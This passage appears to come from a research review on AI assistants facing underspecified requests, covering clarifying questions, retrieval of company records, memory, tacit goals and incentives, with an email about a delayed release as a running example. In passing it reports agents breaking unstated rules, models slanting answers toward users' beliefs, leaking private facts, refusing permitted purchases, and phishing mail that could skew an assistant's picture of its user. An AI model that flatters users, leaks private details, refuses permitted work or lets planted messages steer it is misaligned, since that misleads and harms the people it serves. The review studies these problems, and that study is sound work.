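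The size of that last figure depends on the design. The researchers gave agents tools whose use broke the original rules, and marked them down for breaking those rules even though the prompt no longer contained them. The result is a fair picture of what an employer would see if an agent took a forbidden shortcut that everyone in the office knew to avoid, though it can't be called disobedience. In the example of the manager's email, sending a plain notice likewise completes the task but also starts the penalty.

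Some agents did ask for information. To estimate how much answers would have helped, *AM-Bench* replaces each run that included a request with the same agent's results on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have let agents finish some of the work they left undone, but would not have prevented most of the rule violations. Agents apparently tend to ask when they cannot proceed, and a missing prohibition doesn't stop them.

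Higher stakes don't seem to make agents much more careful either. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of widely used coding agents on 69 families of tasks that involved running and maintaining software. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear. Cues about how much of the system an action could affect made little difference.

### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

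Models may make silent assumptions because they fail to detect the gap, or they may detect it and answer anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations using 1,000 trivia questions from the AmbigQA dataset. People had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and the rest as clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

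Su and Cardie asked ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. In a separate test, they asked the same models to answer the questions, and another model sorted the responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, which an assistant asks to learn what the user wants before it answers or acts. A response could fall into more than one category.

Most models correctly identified more than half of the ambiguous questions, often 60–80% of them. When asked to answer these questions, the same models typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked the most clarifying questions, but in at most about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. GPT-4, unlike most models, identified only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions.

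The models were worse at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones than those percentages suggest. Without extra text, several of them labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Suppose a model flags 70% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the clear ones. A question it flags has a 61% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 57.5% for a question picked at random. If such a model asked for clarification every time it flagged a question, it would bother users constantly and help few of them.

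In the second test, the models were also asked for an answer, which may have discouraged them from replying with a question. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 among the newest.

Newer models still fail to ask most of the questions they should, at least in programming. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 419 incomplete programming tasks, each with a list of the key questions a developer should ask first. The models could ask up to five questions before writing the program. GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the key questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked 32%. The questions GPT-5.5 did ask were mostly well chosen, since 59% of them were on the list.

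Su and Cardie also gave models relevant passages from Wikipedia. The passages made answers more accurate but made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. The models got no better at spotting ambiguous questions, and some got worse. Su and Cardie think that the models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer. For example, a passage about the 1982 film names an actress who played Annie, which seems to answer the question. An email assistant could make a similar mistake if it found one of the manager's old delay notices and copied it for a client with a different contract.

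### Knowing that something is missing, but not how much

A question can also be missing several necessary facts, and a model may notice only one. Huang and colleagues, who defined underspecification in terms of variables and constraints, measured this in August 2026. They scored each problem by k, the smallest number of unknown variables whose values would always settle the answer. In an animal-guessing game, the player might know that the animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Learning whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers would always identify it, so k is 3.

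The researchers gave models incomplete logic problems and asked how many facts were missing. The models said that nothing was missing for only 0.6% of the problems, but they usually underestimated the number. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. When two or more were missing, they were right less than half the time.

The models also had trouble saying which facts they needed. With two facts missing, no model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time, and with three missing, none got above 20%. Telling the models how many to choose helped only a little. When they could ask for facts one at a time, they often answered before they had asked for enough. They could do the reasoning itself, because they solved the same problems when the researchers supplied all the missing values.

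A poor first question did most models little harm. In problems missing two or three facts, they did almost as well when they asked for an irrelevant fact and then a relevant one as when they started with a relevant one.

The 0.6% figure comes from a test that favoured the models, so it may overstate how alert they are. The test covered only incomplete problems, so it doesn't show how often the models would raise a false alarm about a complete one. The prompt also asked directly about missing information and listed the variables. An assistant that receives the manager's sentence gets neither aid. If models underestimate what is missing even when they have the full list, an assistant that thinks to ask about the contract may well not ask about the renewal or a smaller release.

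### Disagreement as a warning sign

Models seldom indicate that they are guessing, so researchers have looked for signs of it in their answers. One idea is to collect several answers to the same request, which should agree if the request is clear but may differ if it leaves something open.

In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) put each request to five models, grouped the answers by meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups. This is the measure of uncertainty used above for the manager's intent, with pᵢ now the share of answers in group i. The entropy is zero if all five models agree and 0.72 bits if four agree and one differs. *CLAIM* sets its threshold at the equivalent of 0.65 bits, so one dissenting model is enough to suggest that the request needs clarifying.

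The weakness of this method is that it measures how much the models' guesses vary rather than how much users' wishes vary. In the email example, the uncertainty about what the manager wants is 1.49 bits. If all five models default to a plain notice, the measured entropy is zero and the method does not flag the prompt, even though a plain notice is wrong for half of the managers.

Sampling one model several times has the same problem, and good guessing makes it worse. Take three assistants, each of which writes five drafts for the manager:

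- One varies its guesses to match the true proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%. Its five drafts are all of the same kind only 3% of the time, so the method nearly always detects the gap.
- One writes a plain notice nine times out of ten. Its drafts all agree 59% of the time, and the method then misses the gap.
- One always writes a plain notice, which gives it the best possible hit rate. Its drafts always agree, so the method never detects anything.

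*CLAIM* contains some evidence of this on real test sets. The table compares the share of requests that each test's makers say need clarification with the share that each kind of sampling flagged. The test sets are IN3 (vague instructions for agents), ClariLM-test (artificially generated requests) and CLAMBER (general questions).

| Test set | Needs clarification | Flagged by sampling one model repeatedly | Flagged by sampling several models |
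|---|---|---|---|
| IN3 | 88% | 34% | 73% |
| ClariLM-test | 62% | 54% | 78% |
| CLAMBER | 50% | 31% | 61% |

Sampling a single model missed more than half of the vague instructions in IN3. Using several models caught many more, presumably because their defaults differ, but the vague instructions it missed still made up at least 15% of all requests in that set. On CLAMBER, the method flagged 61% of requests when only 50% needed clarification, so at least 11% of all requests were false alarms.

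*CLAIM* therefore adds a model that reads the request itself and judges whether anything important is missing. The two signals disagreed on 28% of the requests in IN3 and 47% of those in ClariLM-test, and another model then decided between them. *CLAIM* uses the resulting labels to train a small model that decides by itself whether to ask for clarification. The small model was right 82% of the time on ClariLM-test, 65% on CLAMBER and 87% on IN3, where always asking would be right 88% of the time.

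Answers can also disagree when the request is clear, because models make mistakes. This is a particular problem in programming. Fang and colleagues tested an earlier method that writes several programs from the same description, runs them on the same inputs, and asks a question if the outputs differ. Averaged over four models, only 16.6% of its questions were ones the developer needed to answer, and some of the differences came from bugs. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, treats uncertainty about what the user wants separately from uncertainty in the model's own predictions, whereas simple disagreement can reflect either.

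### A separate check for missing information

Another approach is to use a second model to find the gaps. An agent writing a program has many other things to handle, so a model that only looks for missing information may find more.

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested agents on an incomplete version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for agents to fix. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) had made such a version by having GPT-4o rewrite the problem reports with less detail. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Edwards and Schuster's multi-agent system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. The multi-agent system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

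The same approach did less well when Fang and colleagues tried it on their own programming tasks with newer models. On average it asked 23.6% of the key questions, compared with 19.3% for models that decided for themselves, but a smaller share of its questions were useful (33% compared with 42%). The two studies measure different things, since an agent can fix a program without asking every question on a list. Even so, the separate component missed about three quarters of the key questions, which makes it a weak safeguard.

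A likely reason is that the checker reads the same text with much the same training. If the model that writes the email misses a gap in the manager's sentence, the model that checks it may miss the gap too. A developer could tell the checker to look for contractual penalties, but then the developer, not the checker, has found the gap.

Fang and colleagues' own method starts from possible questions instead of answers. A model first lists as many questions as it can about the task and discards any that are irrelevant or that the description already answers. For each remaining question, it imagines two plausible answers, writes three programs per answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if most of the programs for one answer agree on an output and most of those for the other agree on a different one. Requiring agreement within each group filters out many isolated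 bugs.

On average, this method asked 38% of the key questions, and 45% of the questions it asked were useful. Both figures were higher than those of the alternatives. The method can also work when models share a default. Without further instructions, all the models might write a plain notice, but a model asked to draft one email for a contract with a penalty clause and another for a contract without one will write two different emails.

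The method is harder to apply to emails than to programs. One draft might open with "Dear" and another with "Hello", and few managers would want a question about that, so the assistant would need some way to judge which differences matter. The method also depends on the model thinking of the right question. "Does the contract penalise late delivery?" is easier to think of than "Would you rather deliver part of the product on time?", because the sentence the assistant has to work from doesn't mention partial delivery.

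## Looking up organisational context in records and memory

If an assistant needs to know whether the client's contract has a penalty clause, and it can open the contract, it can check without involving the manager. It therefore makes sense to look before asking. But searches take time and computing power, someone has to give the assistant access to private files, and the assistant may find the wrong record.

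Developers have four main ways to bring organisational context to a model:

- Company documents and databases stay where they are until the model requests something. The software that runs the assistant then carries out the search and adds the result to the prompt.
- Written instructions kept with a project sit in a file that the software loads at the start of every session.
- Memory of earlier conversations is usually a list of short statements about the user, such as that they are vegetarian. The software inserts the list into the prompt of each new conversation.
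- Observation of the user's screen starts with screenshots. A model turns them into statements about the user, and the software adds the relevant ones to later prompts.

All four change the prompt, so they can raise the limit on what a model can infer from it. In the email example, reading the contract raised the best possible hit rate from 50% to 80%. But that calculation assumed the assistant would find the right contract.

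### Hidden facts in a generated company

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find facts in a company's systems. The researchers work for Eon, which makes the benchmark. They created a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls and 2,367 documents. Agents could read the records through simulated versions of common business programs, including Salesforce for sales and contracts, Zendesk for support tickets and Gong for recorded calls. Ordinary code, not a language model, produced all the data and computed the correct answers.

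The best four of six models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly when they could run code and the question or a company document stated every rule they needed. Gruenbaum and colleagues then added eight questions that each involve a hidden fact. They define this as a fact that the correct answer depends on, but that neither the question nor any document states and the records the question asks about don't show. Other data in the company's systems must give evidence of it. This requirement makes hidden facts easier to deal with than hidden context in general, because there is always something to find.

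One question is about the service credit, a discount for poor service, that a customer called Dovewood Analytics is "actually owed" on its current contract. The contract record in Salesforce lists a credit of 0%, so an agent that looks no further will answer that Dovewood is owed nothing.

The evidence for the real answer is in a call on 22 August 2024. At the end of it, a salesperson promises Dovewood five percentage points off for every calendar month of the contract term in which it has had to open an urgent support ticket. The credit is capped at 15 points and runs from the first such month. The salesperson mentions that none of this is in the contract paperwork. The agent then has to apply the promise to the other records:

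1. The contract runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024.
2. Dovewood opened urgent tickets on 6 December, 1 March, 31 May and 18 September, which are in four different months of the term.
3. Four months at five points each would give 20%, so the cap reduces the credit to 15%.
4. The credit starts in December 2023 and the contract ends in September 2024, which makes ten months, counting both.

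The correct answer is therefore a credit of 15% over ten months, starting in December 2023. An agent had to get all three values right to score.

Six models each ran in two programs, only one of which let them run code, for a total of twelve agents. Each agent tried each question three times. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, getting 18 of its 24 attempts right in the program that didn't allow code. GPT-6 Astra got at most 13 right, and none of the other four models got more than 6 in either program.

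| What the agent had to do | Questions | Correct attempts, all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Find a remark on a recorded call and apply it | 4 | 54 of 144 |
| Work out a method from an old report and apply it to current data | 1 | 12 of 36 |
| Choose between two databases with different amounts for the same deal | 1 | 7 of 36 |
| Choose between similar records with no label to say which one counts | 2 | 1 of 72 |

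The paper's abstract gives the last result as 1 of 84, but the total in its results is 72, which matches twelve agents each making three attempts at each of two questions.

These results come from one generated company. With only 24 attempts per agent, most of the differences between agents could be due to chance. Nobody has measured how well a person would do. The remarks on the calls are also artificial, since the code adds each one to the end of a conversation that doesn't lead up to it.

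### Stopping at the first plausible record

In one of the two hardest questions, a customer received three renewal offers and signed one. Each offer's price had an expiry date, and only one offer was still valid on the day the customer signed. In the other, the company's engineering tracker contained two projects for planned work, an old one that was no longer updated and a live one.

The four agents that used Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra searched less on these two questions than on any others. They averaged 7 to 17 tool calls, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six, and they never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest that an agent reads the record the question names, finds a plausible value and stops. They can't confirm this because they didn't keep the agents' answers or the steps that led to them.

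An agent that picked one of the three offers at random and copied its details correctly would be right in about four of 12 attempts. These agents were wrong in all 12, which suggests that they weren't just guessing. Something probably kept leading them to the wrong record.

An agent that finds the wrong contract has no reason to keep searching, unlike one that finds nothing, because it already has an answer of the right kind. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.1, did much better when the data contained a warning. It answered correctly in all six attempts for the deal with two different amounts, where a field in one database named the other database as authoritative. Running code didn't help with the hidden facts, presumably because a program can read thousands of records without establishing which one the company relies on. Finding a plausible record can also make models less likely to ask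 questions, as Su and Cardie saw when they gave models relevant passages.

The word "actually" in the question about Dovewood suggests that the obvious record may be wrong, but nothing in the manager's request for an email does. Suppose the company keeps an early draft of each contract next to the signed version, and only the signed version can include the penalty clause. If the assistant opens the draft for a third of the managers whose contracts have the clause, its best possible hit rate falls from 80% to 0.5 + 0.3 × ⅔, or 70%.

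That is still better than the 50% it could reach without searching. But one in eight of the managers for whom it finds no clause does have one (0.1 out of 0.8). The assistant had good reason to warn about penalties in its draft before the search, but might leave the warning out after finding no clause.

### A shared store of company rules

Gruenbaum and colleagues point out that the missing facts are the kind an employee learns in their first few weeks on the job, and propose giving agents a written store of them. They haven't yet measured how much this would help, but other researchers have built and tested such stores.

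*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from SAP Signavio, a maker of business-process software, that breaks policies and procedures into single rules. Each rule has a name, a link to its source, and a description of when it applies, what to do and why. Labels connect it to a process, a department or a type of document. Software checks new rules for duplicates and conflicts with existing ones, and a human expert approves any changes. When an agent starts a task, the system filters the rules by label and then selects the relevant ones.

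They tested the design on an agent that handled employees' purchase requests. Its 11 rules were spread across five documents, which were mixed with four irrelevant ones. The agent had to create the purchase correctly if the rules allowed it and refuse otherwise. Every set-up handled each of ten requests four times.

| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
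| The five passages most similar to the request | 70% | 80% |
| The store of single rules | 88% | 95% |

One of the requests was for notebooks and gave no cost centre, the internal account that pays for a purchase. Company policy required one for every purchase, but the rule was in a finance document that had little in common with the request, so the similarity search missed it and the agent ordered the notebooks. An email assistant could easily have the same problem, because a legal policy that tells staff to check for penalties before giving written notice may share few words with "tell our client the release slips two weeks".

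Most of the remaining errors with the rule store were refusals of permitted purchases, because the system had extracted one rule too broadly. The test is small, and the researchers wrote the documents, requests and correct answers themselves. They didn't try giving the agent all nine documents at once, arguing that a large company couldn't do this. The results therefore favour the rule store over similarity search, but they don't show that it is better than giving the agent every document when there are only a few.

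A store of rules also has to handle records that disagree or go out of date. Yavin, Zadok and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain*, give an example from computer security in which two companies each have a publicly readable storage folder with identical settings, so inspecting the settings can't distinguish them. One folder contains images for a website, so the alert about it is a false alarm. The other contains payment data, and there is a signed acceptance of the risk for a temporary project.

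Their design stores each claim once, with every source for it, the exact words, the author, the date and the period for which it holds. If two sources contradict each other, the system keeps both and shows the agent the conflict. If every source for a claim has expired, the system marks the claim dormant but keeps its history. An email assistant that found the draft contract would also receive the signed one and a notice that they differ, if the system had processed both.

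In a test on a real company's systems, an agent pointed out the conflict in 97% of tasks where a documented finding no longer matched the live system. This is probably easier than choosing between two documents, since the live system shows what is true now. The software recovered only 80% of the 1,355 claims in the test documents, so some conflicts would go undetected. Yavin and colleagues work for Sola Security, which develops the software.

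An agent can find the promise to Dovewood only because the company recorded and transcribed its sales calls. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI collect the information. Some staff may respond by having their frankest conversations where they aren't recorded, and the record would then lose its most useful details.

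### Instructions kept with a project

Software developers often keep a file of instructions for agents alongside their code. It is commonly called AGENTS.md, and more than 60,000 public projects have one. A typical file describes the project, explains how to run its tests and lists the team's conventions.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents complete programming tasks. They ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and on 300 tasks from better-known projects that had none. Files written by developers improved the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be due to chance. Files written by a model lowered it slightly and raised the cost by 20–23%. Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help agents find the right code sooner.

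Agents did follow the instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. The files may have had little room to improve test results, because Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the task descriptions to be precise, which supplied much of the missing context, and scored agents on whether the program worked. A program can pass every test and still break a convention the team cares about. The researchers recommend that developers use the files for unusual requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

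Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable effect on success either, in 288 attempts at 17 tasks, though the study could have detected only large effects. The near misses that Khatri examined came from mistakes in programming or design, not from missing knowledge about the project. But one file included a fact that an agent cannot guess and can easily use, which was that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7.

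A more elaborate design loads written knowledge only when a task calls for it. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 "skills" in use at Yahoo, where Bakal works. Each skill covers one kind of task and contains the procedure, the tools to use, the restrictions that apply, the possible next steps and scripts that check the result. In a survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. This is encouraging, but the savings are self-reported, and the figure doesn't show how often the agents produced what the engineers wanted.

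For the delayed release, one line of instruction would be enough: "Before telling a client in writing about a delay, check the contract for a penalty." Current agents would probably follow it, but somebody first has to realise that it is needed, perhaps after paying a penalty.

### Learning about a user from their screen

A manager's computer contains evidence of which files they open, what they rewrite and whom they answer first, which no policy document records. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses such evidence, taken from screenshots, notifications or emails, to write statements about the user. Each statement has a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record with full confidence that the user has an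 invitation, and with 40% confidence that they need to buy or rent a suit. When the system makes a new observation, it retrieves related statements and revises them.

In the first test, 18 people let the system process their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They marked 76% as correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. Overall, however, the confidence scores were only slightly better than giving every statement the same confidence of 76%. Shaikh and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.17, while a constant 76% would score 0.18. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much for an assistant that acts on its guesses.

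In the second test, five people ran an assistant based on the system for five days. It watched their screens and offered help without being asked. They rated a quarter of its suggestions as strong or excellent. One participant received a plan for moving house that accounted for their budget, roommate and move-in date, although half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when the assistant tried to carry them out. The participants were all acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed the system without knowing and trusting the person who made it.

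The system tries to protect privacy by checking each observation before storing it. It considers what kind of information it is, whom it is about, and whether the user would expect to share it, given what they have shared before. It should therefore discard a bank password but keep an email about a conference. In the email test, participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as violations of their privacy. Some of these named the participant's friends, who had never agreed to take part.

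Three of the violations affected a participant whose inbox contained a phishing email. The system mistook the email's contents for the participant's own interests. Shaikh and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by sending messages that change what an assistant infers about its user. A client who wanted a smaller first release could, in principle, influence the manager's assistant in the same way.

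### Memory that turns up in the wrong place

Most people who use assistant memory have a simpler version, a list of statements from earlier conversations. Assistants often add the whole list to every new prompt and leave the model to select the relevant statements.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two ways this can go wrong. In 200 cases, the list included irrelevant facts from another part of the user's life. These facts distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases. In another 200, the request called for an objective answer, but the list included the user's beliefs or identity. The median model slanted its answer to suit the user in 97% of these.

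Those figures show that models can't be relied on to ignore irrelevant memories. They don't measure how often memory causes trouble in everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail. Switching memory off would prevent these failures but also lose its benefits, so *PersistBench* includes 100 cases where the model needs to use a memory. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the two harmful kinds of case, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories.

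An assistant with memory can also reveal private facts to other people when it writes on the user's behalf. The CIMemories benchmark gives a model a detailed profile of an invented user and a task such as applying for a loan. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that the benchmark labels which facts would be inappropriate to share in each task, such as medical history in a loan application. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), leading models broke these norms for up to 69% of the facts tested.

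The email about the delay carries the same risk. Suppose the manager told the assistant last week that the lead developer is on sick leave with depression. An email meant to help secure the renewal would explain the cause of the delay, which the assistant now knows. The assistant could use that knowledge to question whether two weeks will be enough, but it should not mention the illness to the client.

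## Incentives and tacit goals that no record holds

A search of the company's files may find only one of the three facts behind the manager's email, the penalty clause. The other two, an incentive and a tacit goal, go unrecorded for different reasons.

People generally know what they stand to gain from an outcome but often prefer not to mention it. They may be willing to share a tacit goal but unable to put it into words. Asking them directly can therefore fail to reveal either the incentive or the goal.

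### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues take this to mean that skilled people cannot articulate much of what experience has taught them. Someone who has written to clients for twenty years may see at once that a draft will annoy a particular client, yet be unable to say which sentence is the problem.

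Some researchers think Polanyi underrated language. In a doctoral thesis, Zappavigna (2007) argued that people do voice what they know, through grammatical patterns they use without noticing. She piloted an interview method that follows up on those patterns. An interviewer trained this way might notice that "the release slips" leaves out who caused the delay, and ask.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of people's shared preferences can't be put into words. The study used 2.8 million texts that people had judged in real life, for example by accepting a paper, merging code or voting for a joke. One model learned to predict the judgements directly from the texts. Another was given only each text's scores on criteria that a program could check or a language model could apply from a written description. The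 estimate comes from the difference in how well the two models predicted the judgements.

Stated criteria captured at least 85% of it in software, mathematics, journalism and law, although the gap exceeded a quarter for some tasks. In humour, creative writing and peer review they captured 61–85%. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgement. Spangher and colleagues claim only that several other explanations for the gap fail, not that it is what Polanyi meant. They measured tastes that groups share and treated one person's private preferences as noise, so their figures don't cover the manager's goal.

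Still, the results suggest that the manager's difficulty is noticing the goal rather than finding words for it. A manager who had noticed it could easily write, "I'd like them to take the finished parts first."

### What clients can and cannot state

Software developers have long had this problem because they build systems for other people. Requirements engineering is the part of their work that establishes what clients need. Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues classified the gaps in this knowledge using Donald Rumsfeld's "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", and added the "unknown known", which a client knows and the analyst doesn't suspect. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) applied the scheme to client interviews. It fits the delayed release as follows, with the manager as client and the assistant as analyst.

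| Kind of knowledge | Who knows what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The manager has told the assistant | The release is two weeks late |
| Known unknown | The assistant suspects that the manager knows | Whether late delivery carries a penalty |
| Unknown known | The manager could say, but the assistant has no idea | The client's director hates getting bad news by email |
| Unknown unknown | Neither has noticed it | The wish for a smaller first release |

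Gervasi's framework also separates having a piece of knowledge from being able to express it. A client may rely on something when making decisions but be unable to state it properly, and will then often say something related instead. One client told Ferrari's team that a bus-tracking system should show where the bus was. The analyst couldn't see why, asked, and learned that the client wanted to be able to switch to another form of transport.

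Ferrari and colleagues held 34 mock interviews with 18 people who had ideas for software, and collected 232 remarks that the analyst found ambiguous. Asking about an ambiguous remark often uncovered something the person hadn't mentioned. When the analyst asked an art historian whether some pictures were .jpg or .tiff files, the analyst learned that no digital archive existed. The historian could have said so at any time but hadn't thought it mattered.

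A doctor's goal took longer to emerge. The doctor wanted software to stop general practitioners from sending patients to dermatologists unnecessarily. When the analyst asked for typical cases, the doctor described patients who had received an antihistamine when they needed an antibiotic. The analyst pointed out that this was a problem of wrong diagnosis and had nothing to do with referrals. The doctor hesitated for ten seconds, then said the main objective was really to help general practitioners recognise when a condition could be severe.

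Hidden goals accounted for only 4% of the ambiguous remarks from software engineers and 8% of those from other experts. The researchers classified their own interviews and warn against generalising from the numbers. The count also leaves out goals that never surfaced, because an analyst who settles on a wrong but plausible reading has no reason to ask a question. An assistant that reads the manager's sentence as a request for a plain notice can miss a goal in the same way.

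Experts can also describe their own work wrongly. DNV, a company that inspects ships, was replacing the software its surveyors use. The developers had already held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and ran regular user tests. Sporsem and colleagues then spent more than 80 hours following surveyors at work, including inside storage tanks and at remote ports. They found that surveyors discussed problems by phone and ignored the chat function built for the purpose. In interviews, the surveyors had made their job sound much tidier than it was. But observation takes a lot of time, and what observers find depends partly on luck.

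### Preferences formed while choosing

These studies mostly assume that the client's goal exists before anyone asks about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often construct a preference on the spot from the options and trade-offs in front of them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews some of the evidence. People's preferences can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they read how many patients survived rather than how many died, though the odds were identical. Neither the method of asking nor the wording should matter to someone who already has a fixed ranking of the options.

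Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, apply this idea to AI assistants. Somebody buying hiking boots can state a budget if asked, but may need to see a few pairs before having a view on style, and needs an explanation of tread depth before having any view on it. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater and let them request examples or an explanation before answering. Everyone did so at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The study counted any written answer as a preference, so it doesn't show whether these preferences would have lasted.

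*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discovering an intent from constructing one. In its model of the user, an assistant can only bring out wishes the user was already disposed to have. In a separate test by Saracay and colleagues, the simulated shoppers also have a fixed item in mind from the start, so that test models discovery too, although its vocabulary suggests otherwise.

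The difference matters for an assistant that questions its user. The earlier calculations assumed that 20% of managers want an opening for a smaller release. Suppose an assistant shows every manager three drafts, and 35% pick the one that proposes a smaller release. If the managers discovered a goal they already had, the 20% estimate was too low. If they formed the preference while reading, the assistant helped to create it, and a different set of drafts might have led only 10% to choose it.

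If users already have goals before they see any drafts, an assistant should show whatever is most likely to reveal those goals, and a bad draft only wastes time. If users form goals as they choose, the order and wording of the drafts help determine which goals they form. The assistant then has reason to give each option an equally good draft, mention the drawbacks of each, and check a consequential choice again before acting on it.

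Both are probably true of the manager, who has cared about keeping the client for years but may have no view on partial delivery until it comes up in a draft. In a study of writing assistance, Kim's team found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of 75 conversations. This is some evidence that preferences are stable, but it wouldn't reveal people who accepted the first decent option and never reconsidered.

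### What the company rewards

Incentives change what a request calls for, even when the wording is the same. Suppose three people at the software company send the assistant the same sentence about the delay. The account manager earns a bonus if the client renews, so she needs an email that protects the relationship. A project manager whose appraisal depends on delivery dates would like the email to record that the client approved the designs late. A finance manager who is accountable for penalties would want a lawyer to check the email first.

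Economists study such situations as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent, human or AI, whose interests or information differ from the principal's. Ellis and Huang (2026) point out in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that delegating to AI creates a version of this problem even if the AI has no interests of its own, because people can't fully say what they want. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a nonrefundable ticket with a dreadful layover.

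At work, the company delegates to the manager, who delegates to the assistant, and what the company says it wants may differ from what it rewards. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, observed that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, often neglecting everything else. The software company may hope for frank, early warnings about delays, but if it pays bonuses only for renewals, it will tend to get emails that make delays sound small.

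Boettger and Greer (1994) argue in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparent mismatch between reward and official policy can be a sensible way of doing so. The company may really want both the renewal and the frankness, and rely on the manager to balance them. This is a reason not to program an assistant to treat the reward as the real goal and disregard the policy.

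People rarely put any of this in a prompt. Colleagues already know it, and saying "my bonus depends on this" sounds selfish. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) attributes most unshared knowledge at work to people being busy or not realising who could use it, but studies have also found that deliberate concealment is widespread. Kerr's remark about pretending suggests that an employee who follows the reward at the expense of the official goal also has good cause to keep quiet about it, especially in a conversation the employer can read.

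### When the employer wants something else

Suppose the manager now asks the assistant to offer the client a $40,000 discount on the renewal to make up for the delay. At full price, the renewal is worth $100,000 to the company after it pays the manager a $10,000 bonus. The discount raises the chance of renewal from 60% to 80%. These figures are illustrative.

The sentence raises the manager's expected bonus by $2,000, from $6,000 to $8,000, but lowers the company's expected gain by $12,000, from $60,000 (0.6 × $100,000) to $48,000 (0.8 × $60,000).

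But if the client had only a 10% chance of renewing without the discount, the same discount would raise the company's expected gain from $10,000 to $48,000. The manager would type the same request in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from the prompt whether the manager is helping the company or spending its money to secure a bonus.

Someone still has to decide whose intent the assistant should serve. If it always sided with the employer, it would have to guess the employer's wants, which may contradict each other, and staff might stop confiding in it, though the evidence on this is mixed. Sundaresan cites a study of military officers in which close supervision reduced knowledge sharing, and another study in which monitoring meant to develop employees was associated with more sharing. If the assistant always sided with the user, it would help anyone at the company give away money they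 had no authority to spend.

A workable default is for the assistant to do the user's task within the limits the employer has set, either in the developer's instructions or in policies the assistant can read. It shouldn't add limits by guessing what the employer secretly prefers. Where the policies don't cover a request, it can ask about authority without asking about motives. "Has someone approved a $40,000 discount?" is a useful question whether the manager is being selfish or shrewd, and the manager can answer it without discussing the bonus. The manager could lie, so for large sums the company needs an approval record that the assistant can check.

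### Examples, past choices and drafts

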